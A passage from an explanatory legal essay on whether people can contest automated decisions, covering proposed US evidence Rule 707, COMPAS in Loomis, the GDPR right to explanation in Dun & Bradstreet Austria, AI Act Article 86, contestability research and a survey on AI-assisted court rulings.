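An accompanying note advises courts to find, in most cases, that the party has not shown a system to be reliable if nobody can explain its results. The party can overcome this if an expert describes how the system was trained and shows, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Under the draft, good test results can therefore outweigh the doubt raised by the lack of an explanation. Garrett and Rudin would go further and require the government to justify using a black box at all.

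The note's questions also include whether the system has passed tests in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether the other side has received enough information about how and why it works. Asking these questions would have helped the defendants in the DNA cases, but it would not guarantee a defendant an explanation of the particular result.

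The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to publish the revised draft yet, and told its parent committee in June that it would consult experts first. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reported that the committee was also studying a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. The committee scheduled a meeting in Boston for 15 October, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* said the October symposium was meant to determine whether the rule was necessary and, if so, how to write it. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

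Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an alternative proposed by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. Witnesses generally may not testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend this rule to AI, so that a police officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the culprit. Courts could still admit some AI statements, as they admit some hearsay. Furman's committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system in that way.

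Neither proposal would have helped Loomis. He also argued that COMPAS would fail the reliability test for expert evidence, but the Wisconsin court declined to consider this because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The federal rules have a similar exception, so even if the committee revives Rule 707, federal judges could still read a risk score at sentencing without first deciding whether it met the rule's requirements.

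## Legal duties to give reasons for automated decisions

Loomis never found out how COMPAS weighed his answers. European law gives people more ways to question automated decisions, at least outside criminal cases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies may still make such decisions in some circumstances, for example if a contract requires it or the person consents. The person can then contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

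Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in a paper that no such right existed. The EU's highest court ruled on 27 February 2025 that it does.

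### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how she tried to find out why.

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more, and lost in 2019. It had told CK little except that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

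CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the 2019 ruling. The city refused, saying that the company had done enough, although the company had sent her nothing new since the ruling. She sued again, and a Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert listed the personal data the company had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

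A hypothetical scoring rule shows why she learned so little from "equal weighting". Under this rule, the company adds three numbers and accepts anyone with at least 15 points.

| Factor | Applicant's record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 29 | 5 |
| Address | District A | 2 |
| Payment history | One unpaid bill | 6 |
| Total | | 13 |

The rule weights the three factors equally, but an applicant who knows only that cannot tell why she was refused the contract. Suppose a clean payment history earns 10 points. If the unpaid bill belongs to someone else, correcting the record raises her total to 17 and she gets the contract. To challenge the refusal on that ground, she needs to see the bill in her record and know how much it counted.

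### What the explanation must contain

The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The main purpose of this right is to let them give their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. An explanation that only reassured them would therefore not meet the Court's standard.

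The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" makes fidelity a legal requirement. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the calculation that led to the refusal. Describing the one behind the favourable score would not be enough if the two were different.

The description must also be concise and easy to understand. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor an account of every step would be enough. This rules out the complete derivation from the model's weights that Erasmus and colleagues would count as an explanation. But a company must still give an explanation, even if its model is complex.

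The judgment does not forbid a company from disclosing its formula. For the three-factor rule above, the best explanation available might be the formula with one sentence of commentary. A company that uses an interpretable model can therefore comply fairly easily, while one that uses a large neural network has to find a description that is both short and faithful to the model.

For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A what-if answer like this can be faithful to the model without describing its inner workings, but it may not help much if the company chooses which change to report. Suppose an address in District B earns 6 points. The company could truthfully tell our applicant that she would have been accepted if she lived there. She might then object to the use of addresses,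 but she would not learn that the unpaid bill was decisive too. The GDPR also entitles her to see her data and have errors corrected, so she could still find the bill, but she would have to ask whether it had affected the decision.

The Viennese court had also worried that the right would be worthless if companies could give false explanations without anyone noticing. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling did not require the expert's list of other people's scores, and it barred Austria from keeping a law that normally put trade secrets first. Loomis would have benefited from review by a court or authority, since nobody in his case, including the judges, saw how COMPAS calculated its scores.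 But this procedure leaves most of the checking to those institutions, which need enough expertise to do it.

### Rights under other European laws

The GDPR right applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The phone company could have tried to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The Court had already limited this loophole in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the Court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

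Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for hiring, education, public benefits, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Someone affected by the decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Most medical AI is high-risk under a different part of the Act, so the patient on our ward would probably have no claim under Article 86.

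Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Some of these oblige developers to tell the organisations that use their systems how to interpret the outputs. Without that information, an employer or benefits office may have little to pass on to the people affected by its decisions.

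Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that it does not apply to consumer credit, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation. According to SmarterArticles, the directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026.

A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, covers police, prosecutors and the carrying out of criminal sentences. It prohibits harmful decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including human intervention. People have a right to access their data and learn where it came from, but this right doesn't cover the logic of the decision. Authorities can also restrict access to protect an investigation. The directive mentions an explanation only in its preamble.

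| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Solely automated | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation of the assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
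| Law Enforcement Directive | Solely automated decisions in policing and criminal justice | At least human intervention |

A European prisoner with a risk score like Rodríguez's would therefore have to rely mainly on Article 86, and national or EU law may restrict that right too. A parole board could arguably comply by saying that a high score was one of its three reasons for refusing release, without explaining why the score was high.

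In 2022 the Court considered the airline passenger records that police search for terrorists and serious criminals. As Górski notes, it warned that AI can make it impossible to trace the reasons for a result and so deprive people of an effective remedy in court.

### Whether technical explanations can meet these duties

Several papers published in 2026 argue that the usual explanation methods do not let people contest decisions. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply formally but customers gain nothing. Some customers learn only that a black box was involved, while others receive weights and formulas with no explanation of how these relate to their situation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a similar point made by Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale in 2017. They argued that scores for each input may be accurate but explain little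 of value unless they help the person challenge the decision or get a mistake corrected.

Górski proposes that lenders justify their decisions as well as explain them. Suppose a bank tells a 55-year-old that age contributed 40% towards a refusal. The applicant now knows something about the model, but not why the bank thinks it may count age at all. To justify the decision, the bank would have to give legal and financial reasons for counting age. But as the example of Tom and the kidney queue showed, good reasons for a decision do not reveal what produced it. The Court's use of "actually" also means that a company cannot offer only a justification. Górski's proposal avoids this problem because it requires both.

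*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model rather than the model. It adds that legal rights to an explanation are weak because they do not require explanations to be faithful, but this is out of date for the GDPR. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a company that explains its decisions to customers using scores from an inaccurate stand-in model risks breaking the law, although customers may find this hard to prove.

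In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that even accurate explanations rarely give someone grounds to overturn a decision. They start with what would make a decision wrong. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that an applicant with details *x* will repay a loan, and let τ be the bank's approval threshold. By its own standard, the bank should approve if *p*(*x*) > τ. But it has only a model's estimate of *p* and a record of *x*, and either may be mistaken. An applicant has grounds to contest a refusal if the true probability for her true details is above τ. She has stronger grounds if she would have repaid, but nobody can observe that when the bank refuses.

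Suppose a bank lends only when its model predicts at least an 80% chance of repayment, and LIME shows that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. The model gives her a 60% chance of repaying €9,000 and a 62% chance of repaying €10,000, the amount she wants. She objects that a larger loan should be harder to repay, and she is right. But if correcting the model only swapped the two figures, the bank should still refuse both loans. The explanation has revealed a fault in the model without showing that the bank was wrong to refuse her.

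What-if answers have a similar weakness. If one more euro of income would have secured the loan, the bank treats two almost identical applicants differently. One of those decisions may be wrong, but it could be the approval rather than the refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would count against the decision itself:

1. The bank had a wrong fact about the applicant, and the correct one would change the result.
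2. The bank ignored other facts that would overrule the prediction. A student accused of cheating by software might, for example, produce dated drafts of the essay.
3. Other models with equally good support disagree about the applicant.

The third kind is the most open to dispute. Suppose a bank refuses a loan using one of ten equally accurate models, six of which would have approved it. The applicant can reasonably say that her refusal depended on an arbitrary choice. But the other models that would have refused her support the bank's decision, and some of the ten would have refused people the bank approved. Disagreement between models seems a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker reason to grant the loan automatically.

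Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence. These rights are clearest for wrong facts, since people can see and correct their data. A right to evidence about competing models the company could have used is harder to establish, because the Court required a description only of the procedure the company actually applied.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are also pessimistic about the what-if answers that companies usually give. Such answers often serve a different purpose, recourse, which means helping people get a better decision next time. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have secured an interview can plan for the future. But if the system had overlooked an internship already on her CV, this answer might lead her to look for another one instead of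 complaining.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions. Our phone applicant could remove the unpaid bill and see the score rise, and Rodríguez could have entered the correct answer on his form. The limit matters to companies because enough queries could reveal a secret model or help people game it. But someone who has never seen her record would not think to test a bill she has never heard of, so the right to ask questions works best with the right to see one's data.

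### Reasons from a court

Judges had to give reasons long before anyone used AI. The European Court of Human Rights treats this duty as part of the right to a fair trial. Judges need not answer every argument, but they must deal with those that could decide the case. Giving reasons shows the parties that the court has considered their arguments, helps the losing side decide whether to appeal, and lets a higher court check for mistakes.

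Suppose a judge hears a claim for unpaid wages and consults a system that predicts the claim will fail but gives no reasons. If the judge rejects the claim because of the prediction, the judgment contains no answer to the worker's arguments and breaches the duty to give reasons. If the judge instead writes independent legal reasons, the judgment may satisfy the duty even if the prediction decided the outcome. The worker can appeal against the written reasons but cannot respond to the prediction, and may not know it existed. The Wisconsin court's demand for independent reasons in *Loomis* leaves the same gap.

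Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, point out that the GDPR right would cover only "robot judges" that decide alone. The proposed US Rule 707 concerns evidence from the parties, so it would not cover a judge's own tools either. Article 86 does cover systems that help judges research or interpret facts and law. But some systems have little to disclose. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges that can predict the outcomes of cases, gives only a general account of how it works and cannot explain a particular prediction.

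Courts may also buy systems whose developers refuse to disclose how the systems work. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on judicial AI, argues that courts should address this secrecy while a system is being developed. A court could, for example, require in the contract that litigants' experts have access to the system. That would be easier than fighting over trade secrets after someone has lost a case.

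Language models create a different problem because they can supply plenty of reasons that nobody has checked. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) discusses *FJL v TGO*, a South African dispute over whether two children should stay at their private school. The acting judge's judgment contained 11 discrepancies, including a reference to a nonexistent case. On appeal, Justice Ingrid Opperman thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She wrote that a judgment must reflect "the Judge's considered view". A decision made by a machine would have violated the constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court.

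Milo, an arbitrator's assistant, once wrote the first draft of an award, and the losing side tried to have the award set aside. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it because the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment by directing the draft and revising it substantially. The same test suits judges who draft with AI, but it is harder to apply. An arbitrator can ask an assistant why a draft favours one side, but a language model's answer to that question may not reflect what produced the draft. The judge therefore has to check the argument against the evidence and the law, which takes up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

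### When explanations discourage appeals

A court that explains its use of AI may also change what the losing side does next. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received neither. ResponseSource's press release of 10 November 2026, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results on seven-point scales.

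| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The researchers take this as evidence that explanations make the process seem fairer. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This percentage is weaker evidence than the differences between the groups, because the researchers could assign people to read an explanation but not to feel respected. People who already trusted the court more may also have rated it as more respectful.

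A court can legitimately aim to treat people with respect. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish two reasons for letting people contest a decision: it can correct errors, and it treats them as people whose views deserve an answer. Under the second, a litigant who receives an honest explanation and accepts the result has gained something, even if the explanation did not affect the result. Fewer appeals may also spare people the expense of cases they would lose.

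But the release reports no comparison between correct and mistaken decisions, so its figures cannot show whether explanations discourage hopeless appeals, deserved ones or both. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 200 of the decisions are wrong.

| Explanation | Appeals against wrong decisions (of 200) | Appeals against right decisions (of 800) | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 480 | 600 |
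| Helps people spot errors | 130 | 320 | 450 |
| Only reassures people | 90 | 360 | 450 |

Both kinds of explanation reduce the number of appeals by a quarter. But with the first, people appeal ten more wrong decisions to a higher court, while with the second they appeal 30 fewer. A survey that measured only the average intention to appeal could not distinguish between the two.

The experiment gives some support to the more worrying interpretation, because learning how the AI worked in general lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as learning how it had reached the recommendation (0.93 points). A litigant can learn little from a general description about whether the court made a mistake in their own case. The description might reasonably persuade them that mistakes are rare, but only if it includes good evidence that they are. Even with explanations, though, participants'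 average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale. They had no money or liberty at stake and no lawyer to advise them, so real litigants may respond differently.

These results would be a poor guide to whether an explanation meets the European standard. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, an explanation's main purpose is to enable people to contest a decision, and it could raise trust without doing that. To test whether explanations help people contest decisions, researchers could give some participants a decision based on a wrong date or someone else's debt, and see whether explanations make those participants in particular more likely to appeal.

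Such tests are rare. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of the evidence, found that evaluations cover efficiency well but often neglect fairness and whether people understand what is happening to them. Courts could learn something by tracking how many appeals succeed. In the example, if higher courts corrected every error that reached them, 20% of appeals would succeed when people received no explanation, 29% when explanations helped them spot errors, and 20% when explanations only reassured them.
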